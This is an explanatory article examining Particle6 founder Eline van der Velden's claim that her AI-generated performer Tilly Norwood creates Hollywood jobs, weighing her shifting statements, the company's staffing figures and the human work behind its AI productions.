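# Tilly Norwood and the claim that an AI actor creates Hollywood jobs

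## Tilly Norwood, its maker and the July 2026 jobs claim

Tilly Norwood is a photorealistic character that the London production company Particle6 made with generative AI (software that produces images, speech and video from written instructions) and presents to the public as an actor. Eline van der Velden, the Dutch actor and producer who runs the company, created the character. In September 2025 she said that talent agencies wanted to represent Tilly, and many actors concluded that producers would soon cast software in their place. She responded in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, published on 23 July 2026, arguing that Tilly creates jobs and does not destroy them. She said that since turning to AI she had been able to hire more staff, and that her small team had grown sixfold, with actors among the people hired.

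Six days earlier she had made the same case to Reuters more tentatively. Halliwell (2026), in *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash*, quoted her as saying "I hope to create lots of amazing jobs for creatives." In the CBS News story the jobs already exist, and the headline places them specifically in Hollywood. Van der Velden also told Reuters that critics were wrong to expect her work to cut actors out, since people still paint although photography exists. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks live-action film will vanish. But the actors are worried about earnings, and the comparison leaves open how many painters could still earn a living from portraits once the camera arrived.

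### The character and the companies behind it

Van der Velden, who has a master's degree in physics from Imperial College London, was a performer before she worked in AI. Webb's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood* lists the 2014 film *Flying Home* and the BBC Three comedy series *Miss Holland* among her roles. She founded Particle6 in 2015. She says she saw where the industry was heading when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and converted the company into an AI production studio.

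Tilly is one part of Particle6's business. The company also makes AI-generated effects for conventional programmes, with the BBC, Hearst Networks and Sky Kids among its clients, and designs artificial "brand ambassadors" for advertisers. This matters for the jobs claim because someone Particle6 hires to work on commercials owes the job to AI production in general, and perhaps not to Tilly at all.

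In 2025 Particle6 set up Xicoia, which it calls an AI talent studio. Xicoia creates and manages AI performers, which are realistic, human-looking characters generated by AI and presented in acting roles. No Film School's *Hollywood Agencies Race to Sign AI "Actress" Tilly Norwood* describes a plan to put these "hyperreal digital stars" into films, television, podcasts, social media, brand campaigns and games. IBC's *Tilly Norwood creator makes key hire amid plans to ramp up business* describes the "Tillyverse", a digital world where Tilly and other characters are meant to live, collaborate and "build careers". Van der Velden has likened the business model to the Marvel universe, with the company owning a set of characters and earning money from whatever they appear in.

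Tilly is supposed to be British and 24 years old. Van der Velden says her team went through about 2,000 images before settling on the face, and that they set out to invent a wholly original person. Tilly therefore differs from a digital replica, which is an AI or computer-made copy of a particular performer's face, body or voice. Van der Velden usually calls such a copy a "digital twin" and expects many actors to own and license one.

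### From a comedy sketch to a feature film

The character first appeared on screen in July 2025, in a two-minute comedy sketch called *AI Commissioner* about the making of an AI-generated television show. Software generated every performer in the sketch, and Tilly was on screen for about 20 seconds. Van der Velden said in an interview published with the clip, Broadcast International's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*, that the company was already discussing the character with talent agencies and that talks about film appearances were under way. Hollywood paid little attention at first, and the reaction came two months later (Michigan Public, 2025).

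Van der Velden set it off in late September 2025, when she launched Xicoia in a presentation at the Zurich Summit, an industry event attached to the Zurich Film Festival. According to *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025), a Reuters report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, she told the audience that agents had begun to approach her after months of scepticism in boardrooms, and that she would announce a first-of-its-kind agency deal within a few months.

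Agents get their clients hired, so actors heard this as a plan to compete with them for parts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Melissa Barrera hoped actors would drop any agent who signed Tilly, and that Natasha Lyonne called on all the guilds to boycott the agency concerned. Fortune (2025) reported that Emily Blunt, shown the character during an interview, said "Good Lord, we're screwed" and begged agencies not to go ahead. Mara Wilson made the employment objection most directly. In a comment quoted by The Independent, she asked whether the company could not have hired one of the hundreds of living young women whose faces, as she saw it, had gone into the composite. SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, condemned the project within days.

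Agencies then publicly declined to represent Norwood. TheWrap's *WME Won’t Sign AI Actress Tilly Norwood, Leaders Say* (2025) quoted Richard Weitz, co-chairman of WME, one of the largest agencies, as saying, "We represent humans." The Express Tribune's *Gersh Agency President rejects representing AI Actress Tilly Norwood* reported that Leslie Siebert, president of the Gersh Agency, had also declined. It is hard to judge how much interest there had ever been. The writer at No Film School suspected there had been more talk than real interest. Van der Velden maintained in November that discussions were continuing, but she would not say whether they involved any of the three biggest agencies. She also said the outcry had surprised her, since the agency CAA had signed Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, in 2020 without much protest.

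On 6 July 2026, Particle6 announced that Tilly would star in a feature film, *Misaligned*. The company described it as the first full-length feature with an AI actor in the leading role (Neira, 2026). It is a comedy-drama set in the Tillyverse, about an AI being with no body and no childhood. The project was in early development when van der Velden spoke to Reuters later that month. Particle6's tools could generate no more than 30 seconds of video at a time, and she hoped to finish within 12 months.

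Until that announcement, Tilly had appeared only in short videos. Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) noted that the character had not appeared in a film since its debut. The actors' complaint was therefore mostly about what such characters would lead to, and much less about roles already lost to Tilly. This also limits van der Velden's argument. Tilly had little opportunity to take a film actor's job, so its record of not displacing actors up to July 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen once AI performers star in whole productions.

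### How van der Velden's account of Tilly's role changed

In July 2025 van der Velden set no limits on her ambition for Tilly, telling Broadcast International, "We want Tilly to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman." Both are live-action film stars, so the natural reading is that she wanted Tilly to have a career like theirs.

After the September backlash, she called Tilly "a creative work" in an Instagram statement and denied that the character was a replacement for a human being. Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) quoted her phrase "experimentation, not substitution".

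By November van der Velden had a more definite position, which she explained in an on-stage interview at the Web Summit in Lisbon, transcribed in The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*. She divided screen entertainment into three genres: traditional film and television, animation, and an "AI genre" close to animation. She said Tilly belonged in the AI genre and should stay there. When the interviewer brought up the Johansson comparison, van der Velden added the words "of the AI genre". She also said she had turned down an offer for Tilly to star in a feature film with real actors, because the character was not intended for that.

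She repeated this through December. In CBS News' *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI*, she blamed misinformation for the idea that Tilly was meant for traditional acting jobs, and said the company had refused every request to put the character opposite real actors. Asked on ABC News about the Johansson line, she said taking actors' work was "absolutely not my plan" (Bernabe, 2025, *Creator of AI actress Tilly Norwood responds to fears*). In the original July 2025 interview, however, she spoke of films and talent agencies without limiting Tilly to a genre, so the December version is more accurately a revision than a clarification.

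Van der Velden relaxed her position again in March 2026, when TheWrap reported her saying that Hollywood directors were "working" with Tilly and that audiences would see it act within a couple of months. For a music video released that month, she had played Tilly herself through motion capture, which transfers a person's movements and expressions to a digital figure. She now described Tilly partly as an avatar that a human performer could inhabit. Tilly was then given the lead in *Misaligned*.

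On van der Velden's own terms, the film probably does not break the promise. Particle6 says it will make *Misaligned* almost entirely with AI, which puts the film in the AI genre, and van der Velden told Webb that she would use Tilly "in AI productions, but not to replace the real". The studio also says that human actors will play an essential part. How far the film differs from the offers van der Velden refused in 2025 will depend on whether those actors share the screen with Tilly.

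The larger gap in the promise is that it covers only casting. Tilly will not take a part in a conventional production, but actors can still lose work. If a broadcaster with one slot to fill buys an AI series instead of a live-action drama, the drama's cast has no job, even though no AI performer has appeared in a conventional production. The rule also cannot bind anyone except van der Velden. She told The Ankler that if she were in charge of the guidelines, she would not let AI actors take real actors' jobs, acknowledging that she is not. She conceded to Webb that she could not promise AI would leave the industry unchanged.

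### Earlier versions of the jobs claim

Van der Velden made this argument about a year before CBS News reported it in July 2026. She told Broadcast International when Tilly first appeared that skills in television would change but that "there will be jobs because the need for content is not going anywhere", provided people learned the tools.

In Lisbon in November 2025, she explained how AI could create jobs. She said some films are missing 20 or 30 per cent of their budget, and producers would normally cut the expensive scenes. Particle6 offers to make those scenes with AI so that the film goes ahead and, in her words, to "actually get more actors into work". She made the same argument later that month in Sky News' *Tilly Norwood* (2025), saying that productions stall because they lack the last 30 per cent of the money, and that replacing some of the shots with AI leads to more jobs and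 more actors working.

This is a serious argument, but it is about AI scenery and effects. It applies to human actors filmed for conventional productions that include some artificial shots. It does not support the claim that an AI performer creates work for actors, because in a film led by Tilly the software fills the leading role. Van der Velden has cited the rescued productions in answer to questions about Tilly, but claims about AI scenery and AI performers need separate evidence.

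Another argument was that van der Velden's own hiring created jobs. At the Lisbon event the interviewer made it for her, saying that 15 people had worked on creating Tilly "and that's job creation". TheWrap's *Tilly Norwood Creator Says She ‘Underestimated’ AI Actress’ Impact* reported that in December van der Velden told the Associated Press she was recruiting comedy writers and production coordinators, and that she liked to hire people with experience in traditional film and television. By March 2026 she was saying, "We're not taking anybody's jobs. We're creating jobs." In the July interviews, the claim came with a specific number.

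She has attached a condition to all this, which headlines tend to leave out. She told Sky News that if the industry put its head in the sand, "then our jobs will be gone". She told Webb that people would keep a job only if they knew how to use AI to do it. This implies that some people will lose work because they cannot or will not retrain, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that nobody's job is at risk.

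### Four things the claim could mean

"Tilly Norwood creates Hollywood jobs and takes none from actors" can be read in at least four ways, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest reading of the claim is that the studio hired people. Van der Velden would know whether it did, and her account can be checked against company records. If Particle6 employs more people than it used to, the claim is true in this sense, regardless of what happens to jobs elsewhere.

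A second reading is that **those jobs are Hollywood jobs**. "Hollywood" may mean Los Angeles, the American film industry, or loosely anyone who works in film. Particle6 is a London company, and a British television coordinator who joins it has not found work in Hollywood in either of the first two senses. The best evidence for an American connection is a sentence that Reuters published in two versions of its 17 July story. In Halliwell's text, Particle6 is working with "very well-known Hollywood directors, writers, actors" to produce *Misaligned*, and keeps their names private for fear of a backlash. In another version under the same headline, Reuters (2026) reported that the company is working with such people to teach them how to use AI. In that case, they may be customers or pupils and need not hold any job that Particle6 created. Without names to check, it is safer to rely on this weaker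 version.

The claim can also be read as a promise that **actors lose nothing**. This is much harder to establish, because the evidence would have to cover auditions that never took place. Having actors on the Particle6 payroll doesn't prove it, since they may be working as writers or prompters rather than performers, and one actor's new job does not make up for another's lost role. Van der Velden also expects performers to earn extra income by licensing digital replicas, but so far that is mostly a forecast, and the performers most likely to gain are those whose faces producers already want.

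The widest reading is that **AI will add jobs across the industry**. This is van der Velden's prediction about thousands of employers she does not control. The headline of Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash* gives her view that AI will lead to a threefold increase in production. Even if she is right, jobs will increase only if the number of people needed for each production does not fall too far.

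A company can grow while its industry shrinks or stands still. The team's sixfold growth therefore doesn't show that the industry gained, though a reader could easily assume it does.

### Counting jobs gained and lost

Economists use a few terms to distinguish these readings. Suppose a studio hires 20 people, two of them actors, to make a series with AI performers. Those 20 jobs are *gross job creation*, the jobs added before subtracting any losses. Suppose also that the broadcaster buying the series would otherwise have ordered a live-action drama employing 30 people, ten of them actors. The loss of those 30 jobs is *displacement*, the loss of paid work by people whose tasks a technology takes over. *Net job creation* is the jobs added minus the jobs lost because of the same change, across the whole industry. In this example it is 20 − 30 = −10 overall and 2 − 10 = −8 for actors.

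The head of the studio could still truthfully say that she had created 20 jobs, and nobody would have been dismissed. Most film workers move from project to project, so displacement usually means not being hired for the next one, which leaves no record at the company that caused it.

The result depends on what the broadcaster would otherwise have done, known as the *counterfactual*, which nobody can observe directly. If the broadcaster never had the money for live-action drama, no one has lost work, and the net gain is the full 20 jobs, two of them for actors. If it would have made a small drama with 15 people, ten of them actors, the industry gains five jobs overall but there are eight fewer for actors. Van der Velden could therefore be right about the industry as a whole even if actors lose work.

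Her rescued productions are the most favourable case. If the 20 people make AI shots for a live-action drama that has stalled for lack of money, and the drama then goes ahead, its 30 jobs now count as a gain. The net figure is 20 + 30 = 50, provided the producers would not have found the missing money some other way.

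## What the company's staffing figures show

Almost all the evidence that Particle6 has grown comes from the company itself. It files annual accounts, which are brief and appear many months after the year they describe, and it announces new appointments to the trade press. Together these records support van der Velden's statement that she hired people, but they are much less clear about how many, over what period and for what work.

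### The accounts and the announcements

Particle6 is the trading name of Particle Productions Ltd, a private company that dates from December 2010, although van der Velden says she founded the studio in 2015. Endole's *Particle Productions Ltd*, a profile based on data from the UK's public company register, lists three employees in 2024, down from four in 2023. Total assets fell by 37 per cent over the year, to about £240,000, and net assets (total assets minus debts) fell by 52 per cent, to about £147,000. The company files the short accounts that UK law permits for the smallest businesses, so it does not publish its turnover.

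The employee figure in UK accounts is the average number of people with a contract of employment over the year. It excludes freelancers, and television companies use a lot of them. The three employees in 2024 could therefore have worked alongside several freelancers.

In August 2023, almost two years before Tilly appeared, Particle6 announced that it had hired a production manager, a producer/director and a production analyst. Advanced Television's *Particle6 Productions makes 3 new hires* (2023) described the company's use of AI as "about creating new jobs, rather than replacing them", which is very close to what van der Velden later said about Tilly. The studio already had a head of post-production, so with van der Velden it had at least five people. Yet it averaged three employees in 2024, so at least one of the five must have left, or worked on freelance terms, for much of that year.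 The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to treat an announced hire as a lasting job.

The company's accounts for 2025 were due on 30 September 2026. They cover the months of Tilly's launch but end before most of the hiring that van der Velden describes. The 2026 accounts are not due until September 2027. Neither set includes Xicoia's employees. Van der Velden said in a statement quoted in No Film School's *Tilly Norwood's Creator Denies BFI Funding Was Used* that she set up Xicoia in February 2025 as an independent company, paid for it herself and gave it a service agreement with Particle6. But the two companies recruit together. They share a vacancies page, and a Xicoia advertisement directs applicants' questions to Particle6.

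The sources for the period after 2024 are all announcements, interviews and advertisements. The Express Tribune's *Xicoia expands Tilly-verse with new creative roles as AI entertainment ambitions grow* (2025) reports nine vacancies at Xicoia in December 2025. In March 2026, Mark Whelan took a senior role at Xicoia (OnScreen Asia, 2026) and Sarina Da Costa Gomez took one at Particle6 (Bhavnani, 2026, *Particle6 appoints Da Costa Gomez as Executive Creative Director*). Particle6's *We're hiring* page listed two vacancies in April, and its *Production Manager* (2026) advertised another on 30 June. Considine's *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (2026) gives the only approximate headcount for 2026. On 1 December, Creamer's *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (2026) reported the most recent announcement, which covers two appointments and three promotions.

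| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | Employees of Particle Productions Ltd, yearly average | Endole |
| August 2023 | 3 | New hires at Particle6 | Advanced Television |
| 2024 | 3 | Employees of Particle Productions Ltd, yearly average | Endole |
| November 2025 | 15 | People who had worked on creating Tilly | Interviewer at the Web Summit |
| December 2025 | 9 | Vacancies at Xicoia | The Express Tribune |
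| March 2026 | 2 | Senior appointments, one at each company | OnScreen Asia; Bhavnani |
| April 2026 | 2 | Vacancies: an engineer and a video editor | Particle6 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1 | Vacancy for a production manager | Particle6 |
| 7 July 2026 | "30+" | Particle6's team | Considine |
| 17 July 2026 | Sixfold | Growth "in the past six months" | Halliwell |
| 23 July 2026 | Sixfold | Growth since van der Velden "leaned into AI" | CBS News |
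| 1 December 2026 | Sixfold | Growth "in just over a year" | Creamer |
| 1 December 2026 | 2 and 3 | Appointments and promotions | Creamer |

### Testing the sixfold figure

The sixfold figure has had three starting points. Halliwell gave the period as six months, which puts the start in January 2026. CBS News measured from van der Velden's turn to AI, which she says began in late 2022. By December 2026 she was saying "just over a year", which puts the start in the autumn of 2025.

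For July, the claim can be compared with a headcount of "30+". If a team of 30 was six times its earlier size, the studio had started with five people and added 25. It could also have started with six, since "30+" could mean 36. The December statement gave no headcount, so the starting number depends on the size of the team by then. It would be five if the team still had 30 people, six if it had 36, and seven if it had 42.

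A starting team of five is believable. The accounts show three employees in 2024, and a couple of regular freelancers would make up the difference. Endole's *Particle6*, a separate and less reliable listing, gives a team of four, but one entry, "Deliveroo Commercial", looks like a production rather than a person. Growth from the three employees in the accounts to 30 people would be tenfold, which is more than van der Velden says, so she does not seem to be inflating the multiple. But the accounts cover employees, and her figure is for a "team", which may include freelancers and people on short placements.

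The 15 people the Web Summit interviewer mentioned are harder to reconcile with the other figures. If all of them had been on the team in November 2025, a sixfold rise would have produced a company of 90 a year later, and nothing else in the record suggests one that large. Most of the 15 were probably freelancers, or staff of other firms, who worked on the character for a time. This affects the count of new jobs, because a freelancer who worked on Tilly in 2025 and joined the staff in 2026 adds one to the headcount but was already doing the work.

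The July and December statements can both be true, but only under a fairly narrow condition. According to the July statement, the team was then six times its January 2026 size. According to the December statement, it was six times its autumn 2025 size. Both are true if the team stayed at five over the winter and at 30 after July. If it kept growing after July, the studio would have had to shrink during the winter, just when Xicoia was advertising nine posts. For example, growth from 30 to 36 would mean the team had six people in autumn and five in January.

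A team of 32 is 6.4 times a team of five, and most people would still call that sixfold, so the studio could have added one or two people after July. Beyond that, the two statements conflict unless the team did shrink over the winter. Van der Velden most likely calculated the multiple once, around the middle of 2026, and has repeated it since, even though the period it covers has grown longer. If so, the team grew very quickly in the first half of the year, and the sixfold figure doesn't show how its size changed in the second half.

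The CBS News version can also be true, since a company of about five people in late 2022 fits the later accounts. But it offers the weakest support for the claim that AI made the studio grow. Van der Velden converted the company to AI production, announced three hires and a policy of creating jobs, and two years later employed three people.

### What kinds of job, and where

The nine posts of December 2025 covered writing, production, growth and AI development, according to Digital Watch's *Tilly Norwood creator accelerates AI-first entertainment push*. Xicoia was looking for people including a junior comedy writer, someone to run its social media and an "AI wizard-in-chief". In March 2026 Da Costa Gomez, who runs Particle6's work for brands, was looking for graphic and motion designers, editors, advertising directors and AI technologists. By December van der Velden wanted creative producers,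 AI filmmakers and account managers. These are mostly jobs for people who write, edit, design, sell or manage, and some of them, such as the comedy producer in Particle6's *Producer* advertisement, would exist at any production company.

None of the posts the company has named is an acting job. Considine did list actors among the 30 or more people on the team, which supports van der Velden's statement that she had hired some. The best-documented example of their work is Jeremiah Krage's. Particle6 named him head of character in December 2026. He played Tinky Winky in the children's series *Teletubbies* and has worked in puppetry, voice and motion capture. He helped to develop Tilly's personality and way of speaking for the interactive version, and now does the same for a range of new characters. Krage told Creamer that AI characters "need more performance skill, not less". Even if he is right,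 one performer in this post develops several characters, whereas a conventional production would normally cast a different actor in each major role.

The terms vary a good deal. Xicoia's *Junior Comedy Writer* advertisement offers a full-time post, while its *Social Media Editor* could be full-time or freelance, as could the video editor that Particle6 wanted in April. Particle6's *Graduate Position* offers an AI engineer £24,000 to £26,000 for six to 12 months, with a possible full-time job afterwards. The company also runs entry-level placements. These may be valuable openings for newcomers, particularly in an industry where much work is freelance, but they differ from permanent jobs, and the "30+" figure does not distinguish between the two.

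Every job advertisement that specifies a location lists London or the UK, and no vacancy is listed in Los Angeles. The social media editor job is "remote / hybrid", with no country named.

The studio's Hollywood collaborators were anonymous in July, but by December Creamer had reported that Rob Minkoff, a director of *The Lion King*, was attached to develop a project called *Storm Dogs*. Considine also wrote that major Hollywood directors, costume designers and composers had approached Particle6 to find out how their skills would carry over to AI production. But Minkoff's engagement is on a single project that may not go ahead, and people exploring a new tool are not necessarily being paid. On the narrow meaning of "Hollywood jobs", jobs in Los Angeles or the American film industry, the staffing record contains a possible engagement for Minkoff and no identifiable post.

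### New posts, returning staff and promotions

In 2026 the two companies announced four appointments and three promotions. Da Costa Gomez came from an agency in the advertising group WPP, and Laura Hafes, the new scripted producer, came from television drama. The other two appointees had worked with van der Velden before. Whelan, whom IBC called Xicoia's first major hire, had briefly been a producer at Particle6, and Krage had been a consultant there. All four appointments may count as gross job creation, since a returning colleague can still fill a new post, but part of Krage's work already existed.

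The promotions went to people who were there before the growth began, so they added to employment only if the company then filled the old positions. Lottie Webb, now an executive producer, and Louise Duncan, now production manager, had each worked for Particle6 for more than two years. Heather Mills, who had worked with van der Velden on and off for a decade, moved from video editor to senior AI filmmaker. Mills is a good example of what van der Velden means when she says that skills will change, because she moved from a conventional craft into AI production and advanced.

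Adding advertised vacancies to appointments could also count the same job twice. Particle6 advertised for a production manager in June and had promoted Duncan to that title by December. Duncan may have filled the vacancy, or the studio may now have two production managers. The head of character presents the same problem, because Van der Velden mentioned having one in the interview with Oliver Webb that appeared around the time of September's IBC trade show, well before the company announced Krage's appointment.

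Retraining overlaps with hiring too. Considine wrote that Particle6 had "retrained and upskilled its own team of 30+". If the sixfold figure is right and the growth took six months, only about five of those people were there in January, so most of the team must have been retrained as new hires, not existing staff. The studio seems to have recruited people with film and television experience and taught them to use AI, which is close to what van der Velden said she would do.

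### How much of the growth is due to Tilly

The posts at Xicoia have the clearest connection to the character. Digital Watch reported that the nine hires would support Tilly's expansion in 2026 and the launch of other AI characters in the same fictional world. If Xicoia had filled all nine posts by July, and Whelan's post counts as a tenth, those ten would make up about 40 per cent of the 25 or so people the studio added. This is a rough estimate because some of the nine posts were partly for other characters, Xicoia may have hired people without advertising, and the count of 30 may leave out Xicoia's staff.

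Much of the other recruitment was for different work. Da Costa Gomez's first major task was to build a division that serves advertisers, and Particle6's recent commercial clients included Uswitch and Deliveroo. In July Considine described the Campaign and Brand division as "rapidly scaling". Hafes leads development on hybrid productions, which combine conventional crews and performers with AI-generated images, and said that real actors and directors would bring them to life. The chief commercial officer's job began earlier, as a consultancy that Particle6 funded with part of a grant of about $161,000. It received the grant in 2023 from the British Film Institute, which supports the UK film industry with public money. The consultancy became a staff post in the summer of 2025.

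Webb reported that Van der Velden herself considers it a misconception that Particle6 is just Tilly Norwood. This is a reasonable thing to tell potential clients, but it weakens her claim that Tilly is the job creator.

A good reply is that Tilly brings in clients. Van der Velden told Halliwell that "Tilly was made to be a talking point", and few studios of five people have had so much free publicity. Bhavnani reported renewed interest in Particle6 after Tilly's music video came out in March 2026, and an "influx of enquiries" from companies that wanted to use AI. If those enquiries became contracts, Tilly is partly responsible for the jobs of the designers and editors who worked on them.

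The timing only partly fits this. The video came out a week before Particle6 announced Da Costa Gomez's appointment, and companies rarely recruit a senior executive that fast, so the decision to expand the brand business probably came before the video. Tilly's earlier notoriety, from September 2025, could have influenced that decision, as could improvements in video-generating software over the same period, which made AI commercials more practical for every studio. The team stayed small through two years of AI work and grew after the scandal over Tilly, which suggests the publicity helped, but the staffing figures don't show how much of the growth came from publicity and how much from better tools or new money.

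### Who pays for the jobs

New money may have mattered, since the company's own resources at the end of 2024 would not have supported a team of 30 for long. If each person earned £26,000, the top of the salary range for the graduate engineer, wages alone would come to £780,000 a year, more than five times the company's net assets at that date. The true bill would be higher because several recent recruits are experienced executives. Particle6 must therefore have found much more income from clients after 2024, money from investors, or both.

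Endole's list of company filings includes one possible sign of investment. On 24 November 2025 Particle Productions issued new shares. It also split its existing shares into smaller ones and renamed its share classes. Companies often do this to bring in an investor, but also to give shares to staff. Within a fortnight, Xicoia was advertising its nine posts.

A year later, on 3 December, C21Media's *Tilly Norwood prodco Particle6 plans to raise capital, eyes acquisitions* (2026) reported that van der Velden planned to raise new capital in 2027 and was considering buying other companies. Growing businesses commonly raise money, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Particle6 is short of cash. But if investors are paying part of the wages, some of the jobs depend on what those investors expect the studio to earn. *Misaligned*, the first real test of whether an audience will pay to watch Tilly,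 was still in development.

Other evidence suggests that the jobs may last. In December van der Velden was still recruiting and said that finding people with the right skills "can be a challenge", so the company has little reason to dismiss staff it has already trained. The three promotions also show that some people have stayed for years. Jobs that serve paying advertisers look safer than those that depend on Tilly's film career, though without turnover figures this is an informed guess.

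Acquisitions would make future headcounts harder to interpret. If Particle6 bought a company with 20 employees, its team would grow by 20 without hiring anyone. Readers would need to check how many employees came from acquisitions before treating a later claim of, for example, tenfold growth as evidence of new jobs.

### What one company's record leaves out

On the most favourable reading, the record shows that Particle6 created about 25 jobs, most of them apparently in the first half of 2026. It cannot show how many jobs were added overall, partly because Whelan left Amazon Prime Video and Da Costa Gomez left an advertising agency to join the company. If their former employers replaced them, Particle6's hiring opened jobs for two other people, but otherwise those two hires left total employment unchanged.

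A larger omission from the staffing figures is the work that clients no longer buy elsewhere. The Particle6 home page offers AI landscapes "without the need for on-location shoots" and crash scenes without rigs. Van der Velden told Webb that a client who wants to show an animal in the snow no longer has to fly to Lapland "with the whole crew". Avoiding that expense is a large part of what the client is paying for, but the crew loses a trip's wages if the client would otherwise have sent them.

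Often the client would not have commissioned a traditional production. Particle6's *Frequently Asked Questions* page argues that AI makes possible some projects "that would never have been commissioned traditionally", and that more projects should mean more roles. This is probably right for a small charity or a children's channel that could never afford to film in Lapland, but less likely for a large advertiser with an established production budget. Particle6 sells to both broadcasters and major brands.

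If Particle6's services replaced 55 five-day location shoots a year, about one a week, the days of work lost would equal the days gained. This assumes that the studio's 25 people each work 220 days a year, for a total of 5,500 days, and that each shoot employs a crew of 20, for a total of 100 days. The studio's headcount would be the same whether it had replaced 55 shoots or none, so estimating the real number would require asking its clients what they would have bought instead.

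## The human work behind an AI performer

Particle6's productions are a better guide to what its staff do than headcount figures. Making Tilly Norwood talk for a few seconds takes writing, directing, editing and a lot of trial and error, so van der Velden is right that people do the work. But most of them are not the people who would have made the same scene with a camera, and very few of them perform.

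### How Particle6 makes a scene

The first step is designing the face. An image generator starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, following a written description, until a picture is left. Each attempt starts from different noise, so the same description produces a slightly different woman. In *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, Priestley reports van der Velden's explanation that designing Tilly took almost 2,000 attempts because the tools were less consistent then. The team spent months on the face and more months on the name, backstory and look.

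Once the team has a picture it likes, it can use that picture as a reference for a video generator to animate, which keeps the face more consistent than a written description does. For the July 2025 sketch *AI Commissioner*, Particle6 generated stills of the characters with Google's Imagen 4, then used the programs Runway and Flux to vary the characters and settings.

ChatGPT generated the script, and van der Velden described it to Broadcast International as "sort of a writing partner". She told ChatGPT about the audience, the topics and what is funny about the television business, chose from the ideas it returned, and revised the script after feedback from a lot of people.

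Google's Veo 3 then generated clips of the characters with their voices, and Seedance, another video generator, animated stills. Veo 3 can produce speech and picture together, so nobody has to animate the lip movements separately. They were not always convincing. Stuart Heritage, who reviewed the sketch for The Guardian, complained that Tilly's teeth kept blurring into one white block.

If a line sounds wrong, someone has to reword the prompt and generate the clip again. In one case, the software stressed the wrong word in the narrator's question about whether Tilly can cry on Graham Norton's talk show. Van der Velden wanted the voice to sound more doubtful and had to find words for the emotion, which she said was "like instructing an actor really". Her work does resemble directing, but on a conventional set the actor being directed is also paid.

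The alternative to prompting is performance capture, the motion-capture technique that van der Velden used to play Tilly in the March 2026 music video. It is the only step in the process that needs a human actor. Van der Velden told Priestley she uses both methods because with prompting alone "you might get lucky" or you might not.

Sound and editing come last. On *AI Commissioner*, the team copied and repaired voices with ElevenLabs, cleaned the audio with Adobe Podcast, edited and colour-graded in Premiere Pro, and raised the resolution with two Topaz programs. Broadcast International counted ten pieces of AI software, but its list has 11 products on ten lines, including Premiere Pro, a standard editing program.

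The script can still change during the edit. Van der Velden said that she could "change that line completely", whereas a conventional production would have to call back the actor and often some of the crew. Actors therefore also lose paid reshoot work.

### Who worked on each production

Tilly Norwood's official website lists two finished screen works for 2026 and two in development. The 2025 sketch, the interactive character and Particle6's other announced film bring the total to seven projects.

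| Production | Status | Known human work | Human performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Commissioner*, two-minute sketch | Released July 2025 | About a month of van der Velden's time, plus feedback from others | None named |
| *Take the Lead*, four-minute music video | Released March 2026 | 18 people | Van der Velden |
| *Audition Tape*, film | On the website's list for 2026 | No credits on the list | No credits on the list |
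| Interactive Tilly | Launched September 2026 | Included a performer as consultant | None during conversations |
| *Architectrix*, short film | In development in September 2026 | No credits on the list | No credits on the list |
| *Misaligned*, feature film | In early development in July 2026 | Conventional film-makers alongside AI specialists | Promised, none named |
| *Storm Dogs* | In development in December 2026 | Rob Minkoff to develop it | None named |

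*AI Commissioner* had almost 20 characters at one point, and there is no sign that Particle6 paid an actor for any of them. That does not mean 20 jobs were lost, because the sketch was a demonstration of AI and the studio is unlikely to have made it with a human cast.

*Take the Lead* has the fullest credits. Particle6's *AI Superstar Tilly Norwood Drops Debut Musical Comedy Video* (2026) lists 11 roles among the 18 people. Most were the usual jobs in producing, directing, writing, design and editing, two were for AI specialists (a creative prompter and a creative technologist), and one was for an actor. The actor was van der Velden, according to Creativepool's *Particle6 London*. The company did not say whether she took a fee, but she owns the studio, so the only acting credit gave no work to an outside performer. Suno, a music generator, produced the song, including the vocals, so no singer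 was hired either.

Van der Velden said in the release that performance capture is a way to bring "an unknown actor like me closer to the craft". She has a point, because an actor whose age or looks would rule them out of a part could still play Tilly, and puppeteers and creature performers have always worked unseen. But Particle6 would have to hire someone other than her to perform as Tilly for this to support the jobs claim.

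An outside performer's contribution is well documented for only one product, the interactive Tilly. Jeremiah Krage, a puppeteer and motion-capture performer, worked on it as a consultant before joining the staff. Creamer does not give Krage's terms, but consultants are normally paid. The company says the interactive Tilly speaks about 30 languages and remembers earlier conversations (Priestley, *Tilly Norwood finds her voice*, 2026). It runs on different software from the filmed Tilly because it has to respond in real time (IBM, *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film*, 2026).

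Krage did his work before the launch, and the software can now hold any number of conversations without him. Alston (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview*, noted that the interactive version already had bookings for conferences and other events. A human presenter would earn a fee for each event, but Krage earns nothing from them unless his contract includes royalties.

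*Misaligned* should need far more people. Particle6 spent months making test scenes before it announced the film, and van der Velden told Considine that AI could support high-end drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". The studio calls the production hybrid, meaning that film and television professionals will work alongside AI specialists and learn from them. That describes the crew, but not how much human acting will be on screen. IBM's writer expected a mixture of fully generated scenes and motion capture. If so, someone will have to perform Tilly for much of the film, and the jobs claim depends partly on whether van der Velden does it again or hires an actor.

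*Storm Dogs* may employ the most actors, but nothing published so far connects it with Tilly. If it is one of the hybrid films that Laura Hafes is developing with real actors, its cast will be evidence about whether AI scenery creates jobs, not whether AI performers do.

### The Cantonese interview

In September 2026 Tilly appeared on Piers Morgan's show, where the actor Tom Conti asked whether the rest of the cast of *Misaligned* were real actors or computer-generated. The software replied, "They're all digital twins, just like me", began to explain what a hybrid production was, then switched to Cantonese. When Morgan asked why, it blamed "a little hiccup".

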